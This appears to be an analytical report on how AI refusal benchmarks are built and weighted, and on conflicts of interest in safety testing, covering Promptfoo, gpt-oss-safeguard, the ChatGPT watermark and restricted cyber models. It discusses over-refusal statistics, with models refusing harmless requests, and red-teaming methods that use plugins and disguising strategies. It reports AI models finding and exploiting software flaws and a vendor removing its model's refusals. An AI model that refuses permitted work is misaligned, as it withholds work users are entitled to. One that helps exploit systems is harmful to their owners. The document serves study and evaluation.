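Scale already had a better design. Christina Knight, who co-wrote the paper, had led an earlier Scale benchmark, *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), that measures both compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. It pairs each of 500 harmful requests with a harmless one on a similar subject. In one pair, about the 1950 robbery of the Brink's building in Boston, the harmless request is for an account of the robbery. The harmful one is for a modern version in which the thieves get away with it, including a systematic account of how they disable the security systems.

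Experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions for each harmful request to establish whether a response would really help someone do harm. A panel of three AI models answers these questions about each response. The risk score is the average share of questions answered "yes", so zero is best. The over-refusal score is the percentage of the harmless requests that the tested model refuses.

All three models from the contest study also appear on the benchmark's public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Fortress*:

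| Model | Contest requests refused | Harmless FORTRESS requests refused | FORTRESS risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% | 21.1% | 13.0 |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 1.7% | 47.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% | 2.2% | 44.8 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the most in both tests, which supports the contest study's claim that it was overcautious. It also gave far less harmful information than the other two models. The comparison is imperfect because FORTRESS covers weapons, terrorism and crime but not offensive hacking, where Knight and colleagues found it too hard to separate legitimate from harmful use. Still, someone who read only the contest study would conclude that Claude was the worst of the three, and would not learn that its caution may have reduced harmful answers.

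The leaderboard also shows how quickly such results go out of date. The next version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, refused only 4.5% of the harmless requests, but its risk score rose to 38.0. Claude Opus 4, in a mode that reasons before answering, then refused 1.9% and had a risk score of 24.8. Anthropic seems to have first traded one kind of error for the other, then reduced both.

The FORTRESS leaderboard records no harm when a developer's filter blocks a harmful request before the model can respond, but it also records no refusal when the filter blocks a harmless one. A filter that blocked everything would therefore earn a perfect score on both measures. This rule inflates the scores of developers with strict filters, such as those Anthropic put on Claude Fable 5 at launch. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests models on biology, instead counts a blocked request as a refusal.

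Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard ranks models by risk and gives over-refusal as a secondary figure. It lists risk scores for recent models, including 13.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 15.6 for Claude Fable 5.2, but its over-refusal table covers only older ones. The same table was already on the page in September 2025. For the newest models, Scale therefore reports the error that worries regulators but not the one that worries customers, the reverse of the contest study.

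A later version of the benchmark, which Scale built with the Korea AI Safety Institute, shows how much the pairing adds. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 1,235 pairs in English and Korean, and separates closed models, which people can use only through the developer, from open ones, which anyone can download. In English, closed models refused 61.2% of harmful requests and 7.0% of harmless ones, while open models refused 23.2% and 4.6%. The open models look slightly better on the harmless requests alone, but few people would accept a 38-point drop in refusals of harmful requests to avoid 2.4 points of over-refusal.

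Lee and colleagues also found that closed models refused 14.7% of harmless requests written in Korean about Korean places and institutions, twice the English rate. Open models refused 7.9%. The study also tested harmful requests, so it could show that part of the apparent safety gain in Korean came from models refusing more requests of both kinds.

### How much weight each error gets

Any ranking of models by how well they refuse has to weigh one error against the other. Suppose that model A refuses 20% of harmless requests and answers 2% of harmful ones, while model B refuses 5% and answers 10%. Give the false refusal rate a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and the missed-harm rate the remaining weight, 1 − *w*. The combined error is then:

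- for model A, 20*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 + 18*w* per cent
- for model B, 5*w* + 10(1 − *w*) = 10 − 5*w* per cent

The two are equal when 23*w* = 8, so *w* is about 0.35. Model B wins if harmless requests carry more than about 35% of the weight, and model A wins if they carry less.

| Weight on harmless requests | Model A's combined error | Model B's combined error | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 10.0% | A |
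| 20% | 5.6% | 9.0% | A |
| 35% | 8.3% | 8.3% | about equal |
| 50% | 11.0% | 7.5% | B |
| 100% | 20.0% | 5.0% | B |

A benchmark that contains only harmless requests, or only harmful ones, gives the other kind no weight. Neither choice is neutral, and readers may not notice that anyone has made it. Laboratories that test antivirus products deal with the same problem by reporting both false alarms and missed viruses.

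The right weight depends on how common each kind of request is and how bad each error is. If a model gets 1,000 harmless requests for every harmful one, model B is better as long as one missed harm is less bad than 1,875 false refusals. A rude joke surely meets that condition, but help with a nerve agent surely doesn't. A model can therefore be too strict on one subject and too lax on another, which a single ranking doesn't show.

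The same calculation can be applied to the published FORTRESS results if the risk score stands in for the missed-harm rate. In Knight and colleagues' paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an over-refusal score of 21.8 and a risk score of 14.1, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had 1.4 and 66.3. Gemini does much better on harmless requests alone, but it has the better combined score only if those requests carry more than about 72% of the weight.

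### EdgeRunner AI and military requests

EdgeRunner AI sells language models for military use, and its benchmark tests whether models will answer soldiers' questions. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates et al., 2026) describes a main set of 221 requests. US Army veterans wrote them without help from AI, and the lead writer had spent 20 years in the special forces. The veterans were to write requests that soldiers would often make in practice, but also requests that current models were likely to refuse.

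Among 31 public models, the share of the 221 requests they answered ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 66.7% for DeepSeek R1. A version of EdgeRunner's own model from which the company had removed refusals answered the most, 69.5%, while the original version answered 3.0%. The modified version's lead over DeepSeek R1 is about six requests, too few to say that it is really ahead.

FitzGerald and colleagues were more careful than Campbell and colleagues about what they counted as a refusal. Software first flagged responses containing telltale phrases, and an AI judge then separated the refusals from evasive answers and admissions that the model didn't know. The team counted blank responses separately, reasoning that these probably came from filters that a military customer could have switched off. Three AI judges agreed with one another at least 98.6% of the time, but the team had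 not yet compared them with human judges.

The choice of requests matters more. The researchers also had AI models write 1,500 variations on the veterans' requests. GPT-4.1 answered 12.5% of the originals and 47.3% of the variations, and most other models also answered considerably more of the variations. If rewording the requests can nearly quadruple a score, the score depends at least as much on the requests as on the model.

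A second military benchmark found far fewer refusals. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) put 519 questions to 21 models. Most of the models refused nothing, and the highest refusal rate was 1.7%. The researchers work at Virginia Tech, a public university, and have no model to sell. They had grants from the National Science Foundation and the US Office of Naval Research, however, and the Navy is a possible user of such models.

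Johns and colleagues based ARMOR's questions on the law of war, the rules of engagement and the US military's ethics regulations. A typical question asks what limits apply to an attack likely to kill civilians, and the model picks one of three answers. The researchers reviewed the questions by hand to keep out violent language, which could set off models' safety filters. This removed much of what makes models refuse, whereas EdgeRunner looked for requests that models would refuse. Multiple-choice questions about rules are also easier to answer safely than open requests for help with an operation.

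The two benchmarks tested some of the same models and got very different results. GPT-5 Mini refused 94.7% of EdgeRunner's requests and none of ARMOR's. The models also rank differently. DeepSeek R1 answered more of EdgeRunner's requests than any other public model, but it had the second-highest refusal rate on ARMOR, at 1.3%.

A simple calculation shows how both results can be accurate. If a model refused 95% of requests about killing or explosives and 1% of all other military requests, it would refuse 95% of a benchmark made up entirely of requests about killing and explosives, and 1% of a military benchmark with none. A soldier who asks about these subjects one time in twenty would be refused 5.7% of the time. Working out the refusal rate soldiers experience requires knowing how often they make each kind of request, which neither benchmark measures. The veterans' judgement that their requests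 are common is some evidence of this frequency, but it does not replace a count.

Developers can avoid this problem because they see real traffic. Anthropic's newer filter refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of actual use. That rate is hundreds of times lower than some of the benchmark rates, partly because most real requests are far from borderline. But it excludes the model's own refusals, and Anthropic decided which queries were harmless. An average over all traffic can also hide a high refusal rate for a small group such as security staff. Outsiders need benchmarks to find such groups, so unusual requests alone are not a good reason to dismiss EdgeRunner's results.

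### Whether the benchmarks are biased

Models do refuse legitimate requests, and university researchers with no models to sell showed this years before Scale or EdgeRunner published on it. Picking requests that models tend to refuse isn't a sign of bias either, since Cui and colleagues did the same. The companies' studies differ from the academic ones mainly in leaving out harmful requests. Röttger and colleagues explained in 2023 why a benchmark needs them, and used only 200. Scale knew how to write such requests, and the contest's professional attackers would have been an obvious source of ideas.

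It is hard to say whether Scale's interests shaped that choice. The company also publishes FORTRESS, which puts risk first and makes Meta's Llama models look much worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A company that only wanted to promote permissiveness, or to promote its part-owner Meta, would be unlikely to publish that. But Scale sells data and testing that can help with either error, so it gains when customers worry about over-refusal or harm. Its research record is as consistent with that interest as with honest curiosity about both problems. Medical researchers have compared many trials paid for by a drug's maker with many that were not, but two AI companies and a handful of benchmarks are too few for such a comparison.

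I would treat the contest study's finding as true but convenient for the seller, and its numbers as too unreliable to quote without the caveats. EdgeRunner's case is more troubling.

The company wrote the test, chose requests that other models were likely to refuse, entered its own product and came first. It then recommended more specialised military models that never refuse, the kind of product it sells. In its favour, it published its original model's 3.0% score, and the veterans probably know better than most AI developers what soldiers need to ask.

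The benchmark is decent evidence that general-purpose models refuse many requests that veterans consider legitimate, but it is no evidence that an army should want a model that refuses nothing. Johns and colleagues based their questions on rules that forbid soldiers to do certain things, such as mistreating prisoners, and a military model might reasonably decline to help with those. EdgeRunner's 221 requests were all meant to be legitimate, so the benchmark does not penalize a model that would help to mistreat a prisoner.

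## OpenAI's safeguard tools and its purchase of Promptfoo

Scale AI and EdgeRunner test every model with the same fixed list of requests. A business that builds its own chatbot also needs tests made for that chatbot, because a bank's assistant can fail in ways that no general benchmark covers, such as revealing one customer's balance to another. Promptfoo makes software that writes and runs such tests, and it works with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and many others. In March 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo. A business that builds on a competitor's model may therefore be checking it with a tool that OpenAI owns.

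### What OpenAI bought

Promptfoo specialises in red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weak points. According to Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration*, the user names the system to attack, describes its purpose, and then chooses plugins, which write the hostile requests, and strategies for delivering them. For the bank's assistant, a plugin might write requests for other customers' data and a strategy might disguise them. Another AI model, the grader, reads each answer and decides whether the assistant passed. When an attack works, the software analyses why and tries a refined version, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*.

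Ian Webster wrote the first version of Promptfoo on nights and weekends while leading a team at the chat company Discord, and founded the firm with Michael D'Angelo in 2024. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Webster and D'Angelo wrote that the firm had 23 employees and more than 350,000 developers as users. OpenAI says that over 25% of Fortune 500 companies, or more than 125 firms, trust the tools. Promptfoo reported in July 2025 that just over 30 Fortune 500 companies were on its paid platform, so many of the others probably use the free version. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reported that the companies did not disclose the price. Investors had reportedly valued Promptfoo at $86 million the previous summer, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*.

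OpenAI plans to build the tools into Frontier, its platform for AI agents that carry out tasks inside a company's own systems. An agent with access to customer records can do more damage than a chatbot. Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026) quotes Ashley, an analyst at The Futurum Group, who said companies require red-teaming and monitoring before agents touch their working systems, and expected platforms without them to lose deals. If Ashley is right, customers were pushing OpenAI towards more testing. But buyers can check whether a platform includes tests much more easily than they can check how demanding those tests are.

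### Since the purchase

The deal has since closed, and the project page now says Promptfoo is part of OpenAI. The founders had promised to keep the tool open source and to continue supporting other companies' models, and they seem to have kept both promises. The code still has the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or resell it. The company has updated its list of supported models, *LLM Providers*, since the purchase, and the list includes many suppliers other than OpenAI.

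OpenAI then closed Evals, the testing service it had built itself. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists an announcement on 3 June, no changes to existing tests after 31 October, and a shutdown on 30 November. OpenAI recommends Promptfoo as the replacement, but customers have to rebuild their tests by hand. OpenAI's migration guide (2026) warns them to check any rebuilt grader before relying on it. One customer, cboisen, wrote in *Deprecation notice* that they had looked for a button to export the tests and couldn't find one. Gonzales (2026) points out in *OpenAI Evals Shutdown* that a test that never ran can be harder to spot than one that fails, especially if the company's release system still shows a pass. The move does benefit customers in one way, because Promptfoo keeps each test in a file that they control and can run against another supplier's model.

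Large customers can also buy a managed service, OpenAI Red Teaming. OpenAI's *Red teaming* forbids them to use the service to analyse or report flaws in third-party code without OpenAI's written permission. The free tool's MIT licence has no such limit. There is good reason for the restriction, since customers could otherwise use the service to find ways into other people's systems. But it also lets a company that sells models decide who may use its best-supported testing service to examine other companies' software.

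Rivals have used the purchase in their marketing. ai-blackteam, a small open-source competitor, advertises itself as "not owned by a model lab". Sacra's *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition*, written for investors, forecasts that companies using several suppliers' models may come to see Promptfoo as biased and turn to neutral vendors.

### What changes when a model maker owns the test

Many users keep a program's default settings, so the owner of a testing tool decides much of what they test. Suppose that model A fails 10% of tests for leaked data and 30% of tests for harmful content, while model B does the reverse. On a default set of 80 leak tests and 20 harmful-content tests, A would fail 14 and B would fail 26. If the two counts were swapped, A would fail 26 and B would fail 14. The owner could make its own model look better, without falsifying any results, by adding more of the tests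 that model passes more often.

Open code is a good defence against OpenAI weakening Promptfoo's tests, because anyone can read the default list and see every change to it. But the defence is incomplete, because only Promptfoo's own servers can write some of the tests. Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy* lists all the harmful-content and bias tests among these, along with those for medicine and finance. Users can read the requests the servers return, but the public code doesn't show how the servers produce them. If OpenAI weakened the harmful-content tests, which are the most likely to expose an overly permissive model, outsiders could detect the change only from the requests.

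The choice of grader affects a test's results as much as the choice of questions. TinyFish's *OpenAI buys Promptfoo*, a newsletter article from an AI company, notes that Promptfoo's default grader already ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 at the time of the purchase. A grader from the same family as the tested model may miss the same faults and pass answers that another grader would fail. Outsiders can check for this fairly easily, since Promptfoo lets users replace the grader with another company's model or one on their own computers. They can have two graders mark the same answers and look at where the grades differ.

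Ownership could also affect which problems get fixed first. Promptfoo's *Release Notes* describe reports that score each system's risk from 0 to 10, rank recommended repairs by severity and impact, and suggest guardrails. An owner that sells guardrails has a reason to give high rankings to problems that its products solve. Customers can compare the ranking with the underlying test results, though few will have the time.

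OpenAI's fixes to its own models are harder to observe. In December 2025, on the day OpenAI released GPT-5.2, Promptfoo published *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* (D'Angelo, 2025), an unflattering safety test of the model. Promptfoo's staff now work for OpenAI and would presumably need its agreement to publish another test like this. They can instead warn their colleagues privately, which protects users if OpenAI fixes the problem quickly but otherwise keeps the public from learning about it. Promptfoo's public code shows when it added a test, but not when OpenAI learnt of the weakness or whether OpenAI held the test back until its own model could pass.

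OpenAI may also learn about its rivals' weaknesses. By default, Promptfoo sends the attack, the tested system's answer and the grading criteria to its own servers, or through the user's OpenAI account if the user supplies an OpenAI key. OpenAI receives them either way, so a bank that tests an assistant built on Claude may be giving Anthropic's competitor a record of how Claude fails. The project page's assurance that prompts never leave the user's machine covers ordinary evaluations, not these tests. The bank can avoid sending OpenAI this data by choosing another company's grader or buying a version that runs entirely on its own network.

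OpenAI can already pay for access to Claude and attack it directly, so the records would mainly show it how rival models behave inside real businesses. It could also receive the records without studying them. Open code shows what data leaves the user's computer, but not what the recipient does with it.

Finally, the purchase affects how far an auditor can rely on a test report. OpenAI says the integrated tools will help companies document their testing and meet compliance requirements, and Promptfoo already matches its results to ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. A report from the tool is decent evidence that the bank tested its assistant, but weaker evidence that the underlying OpenAI model is safe, because OpenAI both sells the model and owns the test. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict when they sold advice to the companies whose debt they rated. An auditor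 could rerun the tests that work without Promptfoo's servers, change the grader and add harder questions. That would restore a good deal of the report's value, but only if someone pays for the work. OpenAI has also brought in outside assessors for its own models, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the pilot.

### The case for building testing into the platform

TinyFish's *Who owns the trust layer* raises concerns about OpenAI's position but also makes the best argument for it. It argues that most teams skip red-teaming because they would have to leave their usual tools to do it, so more testing happens if the platform runs the tests automatically. Webster and D'Angelo say that joining OpenAI gives them access to research on the models and the systems that run them. Such inside knowledge also helps a model maker build filters.

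A hypothetical example shows how strong this argument can be. If an independent tool finds 90% of weaknesses but only one team in five uses it, it finds 18% of the weaknesses across all teams. A built-in tool that finds only 60%, perhaps because its owner has weakened it, would find 48% if four teams in five used it. Customers would be much safer with the weakened tool, as long as nobody treated passing its tests as proof of safety.

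However, this is an argument for building the tests into the platform, which doesn't require owning the company that writes them. The MIT licence already allowed OpenAI to put the free tool into Frontier. Buying Promptfoo also gave it the staff, the paid product and control over what the team works on next. OpenAI could have kept some distance, for example by giving outsiders a say over the default tests, but TinyFish noted that it had announced no barrier between the open project and its own product. Anyone unhappy with the result can copy the code and start a rival version, but it would be much harder to bring along the original's 248 contributors and the large companies that use it.

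### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI had already graded one of its own safeguards, gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of free, downloadable filters it released in October 2025. Nolan explains that an ordinary filter learns one set of rules from thousands of labelled examples. The gpt-oss-safeguard filters instead take a policy written by the customer and reason about whether a text breaks it, so the customer can change the rules by editing the policy, without retraining the filter.

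OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the two safeguard filters with four other OpenAI models on three tests. The four are Safety Reasoner, a filter that OpenAI uses internally; gpt-5-thinking, a leading general-purpose model at the time; and the two gpt-oss models from which OpenAI made the safeguard filters.

| Model | Internal test (all labels correct) | OpenAI's 2022 test (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
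|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The internal scores look poor because the scoring is strict. OpenAI gave the filter several policies at once and counted its answer on a text as correct only if it was right under every policy. If there were five policies and errors on each were independent, a filter that was right 85.7% of the time on each policy would get all five right about 46% of the time. On the same assumptions, gpt-5-thinking's score of 43.2% would correspond to about 84.5% per policy. The two models may therefore differ by only about one percentage point on any single policy.

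OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies or test items, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap is due to chance. Chance could plausibly produce a three-point difference with 1,000 items, but almost certainly not with 10,000. The metric also treats both kinds of error alike, so a customer can't use it to judge whether a filter is more likely to block harmless texts or miss harmful ones.

The other two tests use F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that broke the rules with the share of rule-breaking texts that the filter caught. F1 also hides the balance between the two kinds of error. A filter that scores 80% on both measures has an F1 of 80%, but so does one that flags texts correctly 95% of the time and catches only 69% of the violations.

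On OpenAI's own 2022 test, its new filters beat gpt-5-thinking by about three points. On ToxicChat, which university researchers built from people's conversations with a chatbot, they scored slightly below it. The filters therefore beat the larger model on both tests that OpenAI made and lost on the one made by outsiders. This is only a hint that OpenAI's tests favor its filters, because the differences are small and OpenAI also wrote the instructions for ToxicChat. A more obvious weakness is that OpenAI tested no other company's product, although a company choosing a filter would want to know how OpenAI's compare with Meta's or Google's.

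But OpenAI did publish the result of the test it lost. It also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still do better, and that its new filters may be too slow and expensive to run on everything. Outsiders can download the filters and repeat the two public tests, or add the missing competitors, but they can't repeat the internal test, where the filters' advantage over the models they are based on is largest.

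Nolan's report also quotes John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, who worried that if the whole industry adopted OpenAI's standards, it would "risk institutionalizing one particular perspective on safety". Customers can reduce that risk by writing their own policies, but OpenAI's model still decides borderline cases. If a company used OpenAI's model, filter and grader together, all three safeguards might miss the same thing.

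### The text watermark

OpenAI gave gpt-oss-safeguard away, but it withheld another safeguard, partly for fear of losing users. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had built a watermark for ChatGPT, a hidden pattern that would let software recognise the chatbot's writing. Teachers could have used it to catch cheating. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Leadership Split Over In-House AI Watermarking Technology* explains that the method slightly changes how the model picks each token, and that internal documents described it as 99.9% effective when ChatGPT had written enough new text. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector but won't release it* (2024), the watermark had been ready for about a year.

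OpenAI had surveyed the public and its users about an AI detection tool. In an April 2023 survey, people around the world supported the idea by four to one, according to the newspaper's account quoted in Willison (2024). But The Decoder reports that nearly a third of ChatGPT users said a detector would put them off. OpenAI's leaders disagreed about what to do.

It is much easier for users to say they would leave than to leave, so the survey probably overstates the loss. It is still unusually direct evidence, because it shows what OpenAI knew about the cost of a safeguard while deciding whether to release it. The benefits would have gone largely to teachers and readers, many of whom pay OpenAI nothing, while OpenAI would have lost subscription revenue.

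OpenAI gave other reasons in a public statement that August. It said the watermark survived light paraphrasing, but people could remove it by translating the text or having another model reword it. It also worried that detection would stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in English as a second language. Both objections are serious. A watermark that determined cheats can remove mostly catches careless students. If the 99.9% figure meant one wrong verdict in a thousand, a university that checked 100,000 honest essays would also falsely accuse about 100 students.

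These reasons would apply even if OpenAI were a charity, so the survey can't show that money decided the matter. At the time of the reports, OpenAI had not released the watermark, though The Decoder noted that it had extended its labelling of AI-generated images. The fear of losing users depends on what competitors do, since a student who wants to avoid detection gains little by switching if every chatbot has a watermark. Requiring all sellers to use watermarks would therefore remove most of the commercial objection, but not the technical one or the risk of false accusations.

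## AI that finds security flaws, sold as defence by Anthropic and OpenAI

In computer security, the model a company sells can also be the safeguard, whereas OpenAI's watermark was separate from ChatGPT, so the company could hold it back and still sell ChatGPT. Most software contains vulnerabilities, which are mistakes that an intruder can exploit. A model that finds them can help both the people who repair the software and the people who attack it. In April 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began offering such models to selected customers for defence. Each company built its model, told the public how dangerous it was and decided who could use it.

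### The April launches

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The skill came from general progress in coding and reasoning, so other companies' models were likely to gain it too.

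Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Cisco, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The credits subsidised the participants' security work and also gave them a free trial of an expensive product.

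OpenAI responded a week later with *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), in which it said it was expanding Trusted Access for Cyber to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The programme, which OpenAI had started in February, checks users' identities and then relaxes some of the safeguards on security work. Users in the highest tiers could ask for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work and to analyse programs without their source code. OpenAI wrote that it didn't think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", which reads like a criticism of Glasswing. Yet OpenAI also began with a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

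### Access and prices since April

By June the two companies were converging on selective access, Axios reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to Glasswing members. On 12 June the White House ordered a ban on foreign nationals using either model, and Anthropic paused both for everyone, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Anthropic later restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations with the government's approval.

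Since October, security teams have applied through a single three-tier scheme, and Glasswing's members are moving to the top tier. The terms below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
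| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations on any paid plan | Organisations with an Enterprise or API account | Organisations with an Enterprise or API account |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None; the US government takes part in the review |

Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their registration details and attest to security controls, which include background checks for the upper two tiers. Some uses, such as extortion and the mass destruction of data, are off limits in every tier.

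Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* prices the current model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 68% less than Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2, with fewer safeguards. Anthropic charged no extra for the less restricted version in two earlier pairs. *Anthropic Prices Claude Mythos 5 At $10 Per Million Tokens* reported the same input price for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Build Fast with AI, a technology blog, found that Mythos 5.1 cost the same as its public counterpart.

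OpenAI put GPT-5.5-Cyber into limited preview in May, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). In August it offered GPT-5.6-Cyber to vetted defenders and expanded Daybreak, its programme of models and tools for them, Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Its next model, GPT-6 Astra, went first to a small group of vetted Daybreak customers, according to Enterprise DNA's *OpenAI ships GPT-6 Astra*. Astra's general price is $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to Bonggolto's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

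### The charge of exaggeration

Alarm about a model raises demand for protection, and it can also advertise the model, since a company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling customers that it is very capable.

Bruce Schneier, who writes about computer security, called the Mythos launch "very much a PR play by Anthropic" in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, a post on his blog Schneier on Security, and complained that reporters were repeating the company's talking points uncritically. He noted that Aisle, a security company, had reproduced Anthropic's finds with older, cheaper, public models. A reader of the blog objected that Aisle had told its models exactly where to look, and that such models often report flaws in code that has none. If the reader is right, Aisle showed that older models can recognise a flaw when told where to look, which is much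 easier than finding it in millions of lines of code.

Schneier wrote that everyone panicking was "correct about the problem", even if nobody could say exactly when it would arrive. But he criticised Anthropic for presenting a general trend as a feature of one remarkable product.

Schneier and David Lie made a more detailed case four days later in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security. They said Anthropic had shown the public a "highlight reel". Anthropic had reported that security contractors mostly agreed with the model about how severe its finds were, but not how often the model flagged sound code. That rate matters because sound code is much more common than flawed code, so even a low rate can produce many false alarms. Suppose a program has 10,000 parts, ten of them flawed, and a model catches nine of the ten but also flags 1% of the sound parts. It will raise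 about 109 alarms, and someone has to check them all to find the nine real flaws. A list of only those nine would look the same as one from a model that raised no false alarms.

Schneier and Lie also objected to a private company deciding which systems get protection first. They asked for independent audits, compulsory publication of overall performance figures, and paid access for academic researchers. They credited Anthropic with "seriousness" for holding the model back. They were less fair to OpenAI, claiming it had called GPT-5.4-Cyber too dangerous for the public. In its announcement, OpenAI said it was limiting the model because it was permissive, and that existing safeguards were good enough for broad release of its ordinary models.

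Some experts thought many flaws found by AI were neither new nor easy to exploit, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). *Mythos or mirage* (Jowers, 2026), written for Airbus's security business, urged buyers to "look past the marketing" to the burdens of running such a system.

In Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, called Glasswing "a big deal, and really necessary". He expected that within about six months, freely downloadable models would match the leading ones at finding bugs, and every ransomware gang could then use them. Cisco's security chief said AI had "crossed a threshold".

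Most of these sources had a stake in the answer. Cisco sells security products and was getting access to the model through Glasswing, Stamos works for a security firm, and Platformer's columnist disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Airbus's security business may lose work if AI models do it more cheaply.

Exaggerating the danger would also have cost the companies money. Anthropic gave up general sales of Mythos Preview, and OpenAI delayed Astra in August after tests of its hacking ability. A government that believes a company's warnings may also restrict its product, though it is unclear whether Anthropic's warnings led to the June ban. These costs make it unlikely that the companies made up the danger entirely, but a company might still accept them if the publicity was worth more.

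### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute was better placed to judge because it is a government body with no model to sell. It has also run the same kinds of test since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with earlier models. However, it depends on developers for early access. The law firm Stephenson Harwood points out that the institute's task was to measure the model's abilities, not to judge Anthropic's motives.

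The AI Security Institute tests models with short hacking puzzles and longer exercises on simulated computer networks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level puzzles. No model could solve puzzles at this level before April 2025. One of the simulated networks, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. It finished an average of 22 steps across ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

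The April figures below come from the same report. The May figures come from *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) and *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

| Reported | Model | Simulated network | Completed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower (industrial controls) | none |
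| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | Cooling Tower | none |

With only ten attempts each, the difference between three and six could easily be chance, but the overall direction could not be. In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster forecast, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

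In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra's hacking ability had reached the level it calls "Critical". A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In outside tests reported in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges. The results confirm a large increase in ability, but they don't settle whether Astra deserves the "Critical" rating.

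So the companies did not make up their models' abilities. The tests are weaker evidence about the danger to a well-run business, because nobody was defending the institute's networks, and in April the institute said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems. The tests also leave Schneier and Lie's main question open, because they count the networks a model takes over but not the sound code it wrongly flags. Anthropic's catalogue of finds could therefore still have been selective.

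The May results also support Schneier's point that Mythos Preview was part of a trend. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released to the public about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, matched Mythos Preview's April score on The Last Ones. Anthropic's warning was right about where AI was going, but its model was less exceptional than the publicity suggested.

### Whether restricting access helped

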